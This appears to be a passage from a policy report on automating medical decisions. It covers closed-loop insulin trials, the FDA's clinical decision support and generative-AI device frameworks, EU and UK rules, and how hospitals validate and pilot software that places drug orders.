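Reporting a meal to the iLet gives it information that the sensor can't supply in time. The report isn't approval, because the user never sees a dose to accept or reject. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies of algorithms that handle unannounced meals. Detection typically took 25 to 40 minutes, by which time glucose was already rising and the insulin would be late.

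The algorithms detected a median of 88% of meals, and 93% of the meals they detected were real. At those rates, someone who eats three times a day would have a false detection about every five days (3 × 0.88 × 7 ÷ 93 ≈ 0.2 a day). A full dose for a meal that doesn't exist could cause a severe low, so a cautious system has to give less insulin at first, which leaves real meals undertreated. Many of the studies used simulated patients, so performance in real patients may differ.

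Some of the first tests were closely supervised. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes a residential camp where 16 adolescents used an open-source system in three ways for three days each: counting carbohydrate, giving a rough estimate, and announcing nothing. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% for all three.

*Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement* (Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of removing a human input, a kind of trial that prescribing software lacks. All 73 adults used the same open-source system with meal announcements for 12 weeks. For the next 12 weeks, a randomly chosen half stopped announcing meals. Because both groups used the same software, any difference between them came from the missing announcements or from chance. Time in range was 66% without announcements and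 69% with them, an adjusted difference of 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 1.7, so stopping announcements could reduce time in range by as much as an hour and a half a day.

A newer Medtronic algorithm, MiniMed Vivera, showed a larger drop in time in range when meals weren't announced. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that 24 adults averaged 82.3% of time in range when they announced every meal, 73.8% when they announced none and 76.7% when they could choose. Announcing no meals meant about two hours a day less in range than announcing all of them, but time below 54 mg/dL never exceeded 0.3%. The participants already had excellent control, and nobody has yet tested the algorithm in people who struggle with their diabetes, who might gain most from not having to announce meals.

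Some fully automatic systems still give the user rough control over dosing. CamAPS HX needs no meal announcements but has optional "Boost" and "Ease Off" functions that make dosing more or less aggressive, according to *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents*. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports that in a crossover trial of 26 adults with type 2 diabetes on dialysis, time in range was 52.8% with CamAPS HX and 37.7% with conventional treatment.

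Regulators are also clearing these devices for more groups of patients. In October 2026 the FDA cleared Sequel Med Tech's twiist system for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. In a 13-week trial of 307 people, the share of time that blood sugar stayed in the target range rose from 57% to 73%, and nobody had a severe episode of low blood sugar, according to Bellini.

Automated systems generally still relied on users announcing meals and exercise in October 2026, according to Isaacs (2026) in *Diabetes Dialogue*. That month the charity Breakthrough T1D published a roadmap with standards for calling a system fully closed-loop. The system must work without compulsory announcements, and the user's glucose must be below 54 mg/dL less than 1% of the time. Glucose must also be between 70 and 140 mg/dL more than 50% of the time for the lowest class, 70% for the next and 90% for the highest.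 A further grade within the highest class requires that the user can exercise moderately for 30 minutes without glucose falling below 54 mg/dL.

Trials must also enrol representative patients and show that people with high diabetes distress or poor quality of life feel better. This stops a developer from qualifying with a group of highly motivated people on low-carbohydrate diets.

### Safeguards and failures

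Dose limits replace some of the protection that approval gave. The iLet's algorithm caps the insulin it delivers, however high glucose goes. In the trial, two children had high glucose for long periods while the device was delivering its maximum, and they needed prescriptions for a separate long-acting insulin. A limit that protects most people from an overdose will leave a few with too little insulin, so someone still has to identify them.

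When sensor data are missing, the iLet falls back to a fixed background rate of insulin that it has learned from earlier readings. It still gives doses for meals the user announces, but it gives correction doses only if the user enters a finger-prick reading. Sensor data were missing for about 10% of the time the device was in use, or more than two hours a day, so the fallback has to be safe enough for routine use.

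Alarms give the user a chance to override an automatic suspension. In ASPIRE In-Home, 43.1% of night-time suspensions lasted less than five minutes, probably because an alarm woke someone who then restarted the pump. Automatic suspension mattered most for people who slept through the alarm.

None of these safeguards fully protects against a fault in the dosing software itself. In March 2019, during the Control-IQ trial, Brown and colleagues had to suspend automatic dosing because of a software error that had, in some cases, wrongly stopped insulin for up to several hours or given an unneeded dose when delivery restarted. Nobody suffered a serious adverse event. The suspension affected 33 of the 112 people in the Control-IQ group for up to four weeks, until they could install a corrected version at home. The researchers kept those weeks in their analysis, so the 71% time in range includes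 the effect of the suspension.

Going back to manual control was fairly easy because the pump still worked as an ordinary pump and its users had kept calculating their own meal doses. It would be harder with the iLet, which has no manual dosing. Its users would need injections or another pump, and they might not have calculated a dose for months. The handover can also be dangerous. In the dialysis trial, the only severe episode of low blood sugar during the closed-loop period happened while the algorithm wasn't running.

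The most common problem in the iLet trial was mechanical. The iLet group reported 214 episodes of high glucose, nearly all because the tube or its connection under the skin had failed, while the usual-treatment group reported two. The comparison is unfair because only the iLet group had to report such failures. Still, an algorithm cannot fix a blocked tube, and Isaacs expects clinicians to keep teaching patients to recognise one even when dosing is fully automatic.

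### Why prescribing software is a harder case

Automated insulin delivery can tolerate mediocre dosing decisions because it can detect and correct them quickly. If the pump gives slightly too much insulin, the sensor shows glucose falling and the pump cuts back. Software that renews a blood-pressure drug for 90 days gets no reading unless somebody orders a test, so each renewal has to be right when it is made.

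The same measurements made the trials easier to interpret, because researchers could compare time in range with and without a device instead of asking whether a doctor agreed with each dose. For a prescription renewal, the outcome that matters may be a stroke or kidney failure years later, which is partly why Utah's pilots rely so heavily on agreement rates.

Insulin pumps also deliver only one drug, whose dangers doctors know well, whereas Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for many. Even so, automated insulin systems don't yet suit everyone. UVA Health says some people in certain groups, including pregnant women and older adults, can't use them.

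The human approval that automated insulin pumps replaced was also poor. Russell and colleagues note that only about 20% of people with type 1 diabetes in the United States meet the usual HbA1c goal. Before automation, patients approved each dose themselves, but they had to guess the carbohydrate in restaurant meals and were asleep for about a third of the day. It should be harder to improve on a doctor or pharmacist checking a prescription, though perhaps not when they are reviewing refills in a hurry.

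The patient's presence is also an advantage. Someone wearing a pump can often feel low blood sugar coming on, hear the alarm, eat some sugar and disconnect the tube. But a patient whose prescription was wrongly renewed may feel well while their kidneys deteriorate.

Some hospital drugs are closer to insulin than to a renewal. With a heparin infusion, staff adjust a single drug using blood tests that show its effect within hours, and a nurse is nearby. A hospital could let software change the rate within narrow limits at first, return to the nurse's setting if a test result is late, and randomise wards before each increase in what the software may do. But it couldn't simply copy the first step used for insulin, because pausing heparin for two hours might be harmless for one patient and allow a dangerous clot in another.

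## What medical regulators require before autonomy is increased

A company that wants software to renew prescriptions or adjust an infusion may need a regulator's permission as well as good evidence. In the United States, the need for permission depends largely on whether a clinician can check the software's reasoning. Software that advises a doctor and shows the basis for its advice can often be sold without FDA review, but the formal rules usually require review for software that acts alone.

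### The four criteria

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance on how the agency reads that exclusion. To escape device regulation, software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals and patterns from devices that monitor the body.
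2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results in a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

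Clinicians need more than an "approve" button to review software's output independently. The FDA recommends that software makers identify the intended users and patients, list the data the software needs, and explain in plain language how they developed and tested it. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out missing or unexpected data. Software for urgent decisions fails the independent-review criterion because the clinician probably won't have time to check its output.

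A clinician's review doesn't exempt software that fails one of the other criteria. For example, software that drafts a radiotherapy plan from a patient's scans is a device even if a clinician reviews every plan.

The FDA bases its view of urgent decisions on automation bias. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, an analysis by the law firm Cooley, objects that the agency cites only a 2004 aeronautics paper as evidence, and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. The cited evidence is thin, but newer medical trials support the concern and suggest that the FDA's criterion is too lenient. ChatGPT's flawed advice misled the physicians in Pakistan even though they had more than ten minutes for each case.

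Whether a tool meets the criterion depends on what its maker intends and what information the maker provides. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability, but it sets no minimum rate for catching errors. Renewing a blood-pressure drug isn't medically urgent, so a renewal tool could meet the criterion even if its users have less than a minute for each request.

### When medication software becomes a device

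These examples come from the FDA's guidance. The tools in the first two rows must also let the doctor review the basis for their output.

| What the software does | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warns a doctor about a drug interaction or allergy | Not a device | It compares the patient's data with drug labels or other accepted sources |
| Lists suitable cholesterol drugs for a patient | Not a device | The doctor chooses among options |
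| Recommends one antibiotic, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | The FDA does not enforce device rules | It gives a single answer, but only one is clinically appropriate |
| Ranks depression treatments without giving the doctor the full studies behind the ranking | Device | The doctor can't check the basis |
| Identifies likely digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote | Device | It gives a specific instruction for an urgent decision |
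| Calculates a mealtime insulin dose for a patient | Device | The user is not a clinician, and the decision is urgent |

Whether the software behind the 81-year-old woman's apixaban order counts as a device depends on what it does. If it gave her doctor a ranked list of treatments with reasons, it would probably not be a device, since the FDA gives a prioritised list of treatments for atrial fibrillation as an example of acceptable output. If it filled in a single order, it would be harder to classify, because another anticoagulant might suit her as well. If it sent the order to the pharmacy itself, it would not meet the criteria for non-device software, because it would no longer be making a recommendation to a clinician.

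That last conclusion follows from the criteria, but the guidance includes no example of software that sends a prescription. Covington, another law firm, notes that the guidance doesn't address AI-generated prescription renewals.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued this guidance on January 6, 2026, to replace a 2022 version, and reissued it with a minor correction on January 29. The biggest change concerns software that gives one answer. The 2022 version treated such software as a device, so a maker that wanted to avoid regulation had to offer a list of options even when only one made sense. In these cases, the FDA now uses *enforcement discretion*, which means it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules.

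The software still fails the criterion on recommendations, as the FDA's Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirmed in a presentation to developers, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. Some law firms describe the FDA's discretion as an exemption, but the agency can withdraw that discretion if it sees a need, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*.

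The guidance also doesn't define when only one option is "clinically appropriate". If the maker decides this, a tool that wrongly rules out every alternative could appear to qualify because of that mistake.

The FDA also dropped its statement that risk scores make software a device. It now tolerates some scores, such as one that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and other familiar data. A score that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours still needs FDA review. Gonzalez and Newberger note that developers can't tell where the limit lies between those two.

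Other changes were smaller than they looked. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) correctly reports that the FDA removed automation bias and urgency from its discussion of recommendations, but the agency moved both to its discussion of independent review, so urgent tools remain devices. The FDA also now asks for somewhat less technical detail and warns makers against overloading clinicians with information.

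On January 7, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. The guidance, which the FDA had adopted from an international group of regulators, called for makers to show that the software's output has a real link to the medical condition, that the software processes its data correctly, and that the output is accurate and useful for the intended patients. McCarty writes in *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD* (2026) that the withdrawal seems to fit the agency's recent relaxation of its rules for digital products.

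Device makers are still legally required to show that their products are safe and effective, but the withdrawal removed a general explanation of how to do this for software. The position is slightly confusing because the decision-support guidance that the FDA reissued three weeks later still lists the international version among its existing policies.

### An autonomous device that had to meet preset targets

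In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image or the result. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software recommends a visit to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months.

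Michael Abràmoff, founder of the company behind the device, published the main trial with colleagues in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes, none with known retinopathy, at ten primary care sites. The company froze the software before the trial began. A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin judged the same eyes independently, using better images than the software had.

The researchers set targets in advance. *Sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom the device detects, had to be at least 85%. *Specificity*, the share of people without it whom the device clears, had to be at least 82.5%. Among the 819 people with usable results, the device detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. After adjusting for how they had recruited participants, the researchers put sensitivity at 87.2% and specificity at 90.7%.

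Both figures met the targets, but the study included only 198 people with the disease, so the true sensitivity could have been as low as about 82%. The device also assigned 25 people with the disease to rescreening in a year, and 65 of its 238 referrals (about 27%) were unnecessary. Those error rates may be acceptable for a screening test, since many people with diabetes miss their eye examinations and a wrong referral leads only to an extra visit. They would be far too high for software that starts anticoagulants.

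The trial provided much better evidence than an agreement rate from a company's own reviewers. The reading centre gave its answers without seeing the software's, and the trial counted missed disease separately from false alarms. The trial didn't test whether patients kept their sight, but it was already well established that treating retinopathy helps prevent blindness.

IDx-DR also shows that autonomy doesn't have to be increased in steps if the scope is narrow enough. The FDA authorised it for one disease and one camera model, and excluded people who already had symptoms such as persistent vision loss. A company could test renewals of a single blood-pressure drug in much the same way, with independent doctors reviewing full records to establish the right answer, but doing this for 192 drugs at once would be far harder.

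### Devices that keep adjusting treatment

The FDA's 2023 guidance on *physiologic closed-loop control* covers devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically, such as a ventilator that changes its settings in response to blood oxygen. Such a device makes many decisions about one patient, so accuracy on separate cases isn't enough.

Under the guidance, makers should consider the whole control loop, including whether the sensor is accurate enough to control treatment, how the device detects bad data, and how it responds. For example, if a pump controls a drug that raises blood pressure and its sensor slips and reads too low, the pump would keep adding the drug even when the patient's pressure was already high. A device therefore needs a safe fallback mode and has to alert staff when it switches to that mode.

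The guidance also treats some effects on staff as hazards of the device. Nurses who no longer adjust a drug by hand may trust the machine too much, lose track of the patient's condition or get out of practice. Makers can use simulated patients for some testing, as insulin researchers do, but must show that the simulation is realistic enough for the purpose.

### Generative and agentic AI

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use *generative AI*, which produces new text or other content and can give different answers to the same question. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets no requirements, and the agency says the paper doesn't address whether the ideas would need new legal powers.

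The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, describes the paper's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Telling a patient how to adjust their long-acting insulin ranks high even though the software only provides information, and adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the risk.

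The FDA is considering testing such devices in roughly the way doctors are tested. A maker would first run the finished product, not just the underlying model, through a large set of simulated tasks. For *agentic* software, which plans and carries out several steps, the tasks would check whether the software stays within its limits, detects when a tool has failed, and stops for a person before doing anything irreversible. The FDA would also count unnecessary escalation as a failure, whereas Utah welcomes overcaution in a new system.

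The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It could test the software on past records, run it in silent mode, test it with trained actors, have experts review real cases, or conduct a prospective study. Riskier software would need stronger evidence, but not every product would need a prospective study.

The FDA is considering the paper's most important idea, which is to accept more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* suggests that the agency may need new powers for the monitoring, while the tests before sale seem to fit its existing procedures. If so, relaxing the tests before Congress grants those powers would be risky.

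Very few products have tested the current rules. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. However, Innolitics says that in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a product in which a language model talks to the patient while a fixed protocol makes the decisions. If that description is right, UpDoc is a useful precedent for limiting autonomy, but not evidence that the FDA would let a language model choose a dose.

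### Doctor or device

American states license doctors and decide who may prescribe. The FDA regulates medical devices. This division worked well enough while every prescriber was a person, but an AI prescriber does a doctor's job and may also count as a medical device.

Utah and Doctronic treat the software's renewals as part of the practice of medicine, which would put them under state authority. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that the software meets the definition of a device in FDA guidance. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants the pilots suspended, quotes a New England Journal of Medicine article that also says the software is probably a device.

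The two positions are compatible, because a state can permit the prescribing while federal law still requires authorisation for the software. The argument for federal jurisdiction seems strong. Doctronic's software interviews patients directly and, in the later phases, sends the renewal before a clinician has seen it, so it doesn't fit the exclusion for software that advises professionals. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's discussion paper also uses prescribing medication as an example of what a fully autonomous device might do. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers still question how far the agency's authority extends over software that does a doctor's work.

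The FDA hasn't publicly settled whether Doctronic needs its authorisation. In July 2026 a spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The FDA's inaction lets the pilot continue, but it isn't a finding that the software is safe or that the company needs no authorisation.

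The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would allow AI to count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if it had authorisation from the state and approval, clearance or authorisation from the FDA. This would be a stricter condition than Doctronic has faced in Utah.

The bill to let AI prescribe drugs leaves most safety questions to others. According to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025), Stephan Fihn, a professor of medicine, told MedPage Today that the bill doesn't specify which drugs or settings it covers or whether a doctor must review the prescriptions.

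Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025. A similar bill from 2023 never left committee. PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the current bill as still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Meanwhile, states are acting separately. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licences for AI medical services. Bressman supports licensing in principle but wants common national standards, as doctors have. Otherwise, a company whose software failed one state's test could launch it in another.

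### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union regulates medical AI under both its device law and its AI Act. The device law is stricter than the American rules for much decision support, because software that provides information for treatment decisions normally counts as a medical device even when a doctor can check its reasoning. An independent body must assess most such software before it goes on sale. The highest risk class includes software whose mistakes could cause death or irreversible harm, and closed-loop treatment systems.

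Article 14 of the AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include medical AI that needs an independent assessment under device law. Makers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The oversight must suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each medical action. A hospital could in principle comply through retrospective review or a stop button, if that was adequate for the risk. The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

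The article also requires makers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but experiments have found little benefit from teaching people about the bias. A maker that supplied only a warning and a training video would do little to increase the share of errors that overseers catch.

These duties don't yet apply. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Device law still regulates medical AI in the meantime.

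EU law also defines a medical prescription as one issued by a qualified professional. An AI prescriber would therefore face a legal obstacle even if its software met every device requirement.

The United Kingdom is still working out its approach. Its Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) started the AI Airlock programme in 2024. Companies work with the MHRA to test products that existing rules handle poorly, including software that summarises radiology reports. The MHRA uses the results to learn what evidence it should ask for. Unlike Utah's sandbox, the Airlock doesn't suspend the rules for a product or give it permission to act on patients.

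In September 2025 the MHRA also set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. American and British officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. British law, like EU law, lets only certain health professionals prescribe, so a company couldn't copy Utah's pilots in Britain unless the law changed.

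### Arguments about the FDA's lighter approach

Supporters of lighter rules can point to problems with the old ones. Forcing software to list several drugs when only one is suitable makes a doctor's job harder and may introduce a mistake. Delaying useful software also delays its benefits. Correct alerts, for example, prevented most of the Australian medical students' dangerous prescriptions.

Innolitics argues that studies done before sale test one version of a product on one group of patients, while monitoring after sale can find failures that nobody predicted. It also says the cost of these early studies can bankrupt companies before they have any revenue. The consultancy has a commercial interest in the change, but it is right that a study done before sale can't show how software will perform after its model or its patients have changed.

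The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging software by how independently it operates and the consequences of its errors. It warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper and that their advice differed widely.

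Critics worry that patients will bear the risk of products that nobody has tested properly. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of safety. They note that risk scores and likely diagnoses can harm patients if the maker hasn't validated them, and that the agency made its January changes without first asking for public comment. Bressman objects to companies choosing their own benchmarks, launching their products and promising to study performance later.

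Monitoring is also a poor substitute for testing when errors are rare and slow to appear. Sampled review could take years to reveal an error that happens once in 1,000 renewals. A study before launch can deliberately include many difficult cases without any patient having to take the wrong drug.

The case for relaxing the rules is strongest for advice on decisions that aren't urgent, where the doctor has the patient's data and enough time to use it. The case is much weaker for software that acts alone, because its errors reach the patient directly. The FDA's guidance broadly reflects this difference, but the agency's handling of Utah so far doesn't.

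The January guidance also doesn't require closer monitoring in exchange for less review before sale, as the August paper proposes. When the FDA declines to enforce device rules for a tool that recommends a single drug, the maker avoids that review without having to accept closer monitoring. The FDA could instead decline enforcement only for makers that report serious errors and publish how often clinicians catch the tool's mistakes. Without a condition like this, a hospital that buys the tool will have to collect that evidence itself.

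## What hospitals require before a system may act

A hospital can refuse software that the law allows, and it usually has evidence that a tool works on its own patients only if it gathers that evidence itself. Brian Anderson heads the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit that promotes responsible medical AI. He considers the lack of proof that tools work a bigger obstacle than policy, according to Hughes (2026) in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*.

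### One proposal, from intake to pilot

Suppose a company offers a hospital some software that orders potassium for patients whose potassium level is low. Doctors replace potassium many times a day because a shortage can disturb the heart's rhythm. But too much can stop the heart, especially in patients whose kidneys can't clear the excess.

First, the department requesting the software describes what it does, which patients it is for and what happens if it is wrong. The risk rating should depend mainly on what the software is allowed to do with its answer. The same model could show a doctor a reminder, draft an order or send an order straight to the pharmacy, and sending an order requires far more evidence than showing a reminder.

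*Standing on FURM Ground* (Callahan et al., 2024) describes Stanford Health Care's intake process. A team simulates how useful a tool would be, projects its costs, checks whether the hospital's computers can support it and reviews the ethics. The simulation includes what staff can do with the output, since an accurate prediction is little use if nobody has time to act on it. The team assessed six proposals, and two went on to planning and implementation.

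Hospitals could also copy some of what Utah asks of companies. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* requires an applicant to provide its insurance policy and a working demonstration for officials to attack. If the product uses generative AI, the applicant must also list the test cases from its own attempts to break the product. A reviewer can use that list to see what the company did not try.

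The AI governance committee examines the software, and the pharmacy and therapeutics committee, which controls the hospital's formulary, examines what the software would order. A model could do well on every accuracy test and still order potassium infusions at a rate that the hospital allows only for patients on a heart monitor, a problem that a pharmacist would probably notice sooner than a data scientist.

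The next step is local validation, in which the hospital tests the software on its own past cases. Suppose it runs the software on 2,000 cases of low potassium and experts find no dangerous orders. By the rule of three, the true rate of dangerous orders is probably below 0.15%. But if only 60 of those patients had severe kidney disease, the upper limit for that group is 5%, and these are the patients a wrong dose is most likely to kill. Lowering that limit to 1% requires 300 such patients and still no dangerous orders, so the hospital should search several years of records for them instead of taking cases as they come.

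*A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models* (Bedoya et al., 2022) describes how Duke Health takes a model through development, silent evaluation, effectiveness evaluation and general deployment, reviewing the evidence before each move. Duke was managing 52 models this way when the paper was written. Most hospital models of that period produced predictions for clinicians, so Duke's record shows that a large hospital can run such a process, but not how well it would work for software that places orders.

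Before the pilot starts, the hospital needs to name a clinician who is responsible for the system. This person should work where staff use the software, see every serious error and have the power to switch it off without calling a meeting. Someone who can only report problems to the vendor will find it hard to stop them from getting worse.

A sensible pilot of the potassium software would use one ward where nurses already repeat the blood test within hours and a doctor approves every order. Before the pilot starts, the committee should write down what result would end it. Staff would record dangerous orders, missed patients and the time each approval takes. The committee would then decide whether to add a second ward and, separately, whether orders in the first ward still need approval in advance.

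A hospital may also have a financial stake in the software it evaluates. Repertoire (2025), a trade magazine, reports that Intermountain Health, a large Utah-based health system, arranged for its data team to validate Layer Health's software before using it to extract information from patients' charts. Under the same deal, Intermountain's venture arm was investing in Layer Health. The validation may have been sound, but for software that orders drugs, it would be better for people with no stake in the company to judge the disagreements.

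### How many hospitals test locally

Many hospitals use predictive models that they have not tested on their own data. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, mostly from the company that supplied their record system. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with more money and those that built their own models were more likely to test.

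A US government brief on the following year's survey gives higher figures. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 82% evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. That looks like progress, although neither survey measured how good the tests were. A hospital that compared one model's output with a few dozen charts could answer yes, and so could one that ran a three-month silent trial.

The gap between rich and poor hospitals is more worrying than the average across hospitals. A small rural hospital may benefit most from software that does a specialist's work but have nobody on staff who can test it.

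### The Joint Commission's guidance

In September 2025 CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, issued *Guidance on Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, which CHAI (2025) presents as a basis for hospitals' internal governance. The guidance's seven elements are governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety problems, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. *5 Fast Facts* (2025), from Pennsylvania's hospital association, HAP, says hospitals should set up formal teams to manage AI.

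The guidance advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool, how they checked it for bias, and how the hospital can validate it on its own patients. After installation, hospitals should keep monitoring performance, most closely for the tools that most directly affect care. ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* notes that hospitals should also have policies on local validation and monitoring.

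*Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues) describes the guidance as voluntary. It could still be influential. The Joint Commission (2025) says the partnership is meant to reach more than 80% of US healthcare organisations, and a lawyer for an injured patient could ask why a hospital had ignored its accreditor's advice. The two organisations also planned detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification programme, according to 24x7, a magazine for hospital equipment staff.

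The guidance is a reasonable checklist for a hospital that has no process. It is much less useful to the committee considering the potassium software, because it sets no minimum number of cases, no acceptable error rate and no test that a system must pass before it may act without approval.

### The rule that pharmacists review orders first

Hospitals have long dealt with a similar problem in the pharmacy. Under a long-standing Joint Commission rule, a pharmacist reviews each medication order before staff dispense the drug or take it from a ward cabinet. Medicare's guidance to hospitals also calls for review before the first dose, except in emergencies.

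The exceptions depend on who is present and how long the patient can wait:

- A practitioner who orders, prepares and gives the drug personally, as an anaesthetist often does, doesn't need a pharmacist's review.
- Nobody has to wait for a pharmacist if the delay would harm the patient.
- In an emergency department, a nurse may give a drug before the review if the practitioner who ordered it is available to intervene at once.
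- If the pharmacy closes at night, another qualified professional may review the order, and a pharmacist checks it later.

In three of these four cases, another safeguard, such as a nearby practitioner or a later review, replaces the pharmacist's check. In the other, waiting is more dangerous than skipping the check. None of the exceptions depends on a finding that the drug is safe in general. The exceptions probably explain why the rule hasn't stopped most US hospitals from using autoverification. In an emergency department, the exception covers the order whether or not software has approved it.

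### What automatic verification saves and misses

An autoverification rule is usually a short list of conditions. For example, the system might release an order for paracetamol tablets if the patient is an adult, the dose is within the usual range, the order comes from the emergency department and no allergy or interaction alert has appeared. If any condition fails, the order goes to a pharmacist.

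In the paediatric emergency department that Todd and colleagues studied, roughly 32,000 orders bypassed pharmacist review. Spending 30 seconds on each would have taken one pharmacist about 267 hours, or just under seven weeks of full-time work. Bypassing review may help patients more than it helps the pharmacy, since a child in pain doesn't have to wait while a pharmacist works through a queue of orders.

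Whether 267 hours is worth saving depends on how many errors the pharmacist would have caught. If 1% of those orders contained an error that a pharmacist would have stopped, review would have prevented 320 errors, or one for every 50 minutes of work, and few hospitals would find a better use for a pharmacist's time. At 0.1%, review would have prevented about one error every eight hours, and the pharmacist would probably do more good on the ward, talking to patients who take many drugs. Flynn made the general argument in *Opportunity cost of pharmacists' nearly universal prospective order review* (2009), a commentary on what hospitals give up by having pharmacists read almost every order.

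Little evidence exists for choosing between those two rates, but hospitals that already autoverify could add to it by having a pharmacist review a random sample of released orders and publishing the error rate for each drug.

Software can also sort orders with a model trained on pharmacists' past decisions. *A machine learning-based clinical decision support system to identify prescriptions with a high risk of medication error* (Corny et al., 2020) describes a test of one such model at a Paris hospital. The model flagged 74% of the prescriptions that needed a pharmacist's intervention, and 74% of its flags were correct. That would be very useful for deciding what a busy pharmacist should read first, but if the hospital released every unflagged prescription unread, about a quarter of the problem prescriptions would get through.

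Existing autoverification rules were also written for doctors' orders. If AI software begins placing orders in the same system, those rules could release them with no human judgement, since the nurse's barcode scan confirms only that the drug matches the order. A hospital that meant to remove only the doctor's decision could therefore remove the pharmacist's review too. Before the potassium software goes live, the hospital should make sure that every autoverification rule excludes the software's orders.

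### Hospital agents and the ADVOCATE programme

Hospital software in 2026 mostly prepares orders for a clinician to sign. Epic's AI Charting, for example, listens to a visit, drafts the note and queues orders for the doctor. The most ambitious attempt to go further is ADVOCATE, a US government programme to build an AI agent for people with heart disease. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) runs the four-year, $62.7 million programme and has committed up to $33.7 million in the first year.

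The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) says the agents should be able to write and change prescriptions. BenefitsPRO (2026) gives as examples deciding whether a patient is in heart failure and increasing a medication, which a cardiologist could do by phone. Heart failure suits staged autonomy fairly well. Clinicians raise the doses of several drugs in steps, checking blood pressure, kidney function and potassium along the way, so a mistake may show up before the next increase. Many patients never reach an effective dose because nobody has time for all the steps.

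Three companies are building competing agents. Atman Health combines a spoken interface with a decision engine based on clinical evidence. Tempus AI is adding continuous monitoring to an existing patient app. Updoc uses a language model for the conversation and a separate rules system, written by clinicians, to check every proposed action against approved protocols before the software carries it out. Updoc's design is the easiest for a drug committee to assess because the committee can read the rules. However, it still depends on the language model to record what the patient said correctly. A rule that blocks a dose increase for dizzy patients doesn't help if the model never records the dizziness.

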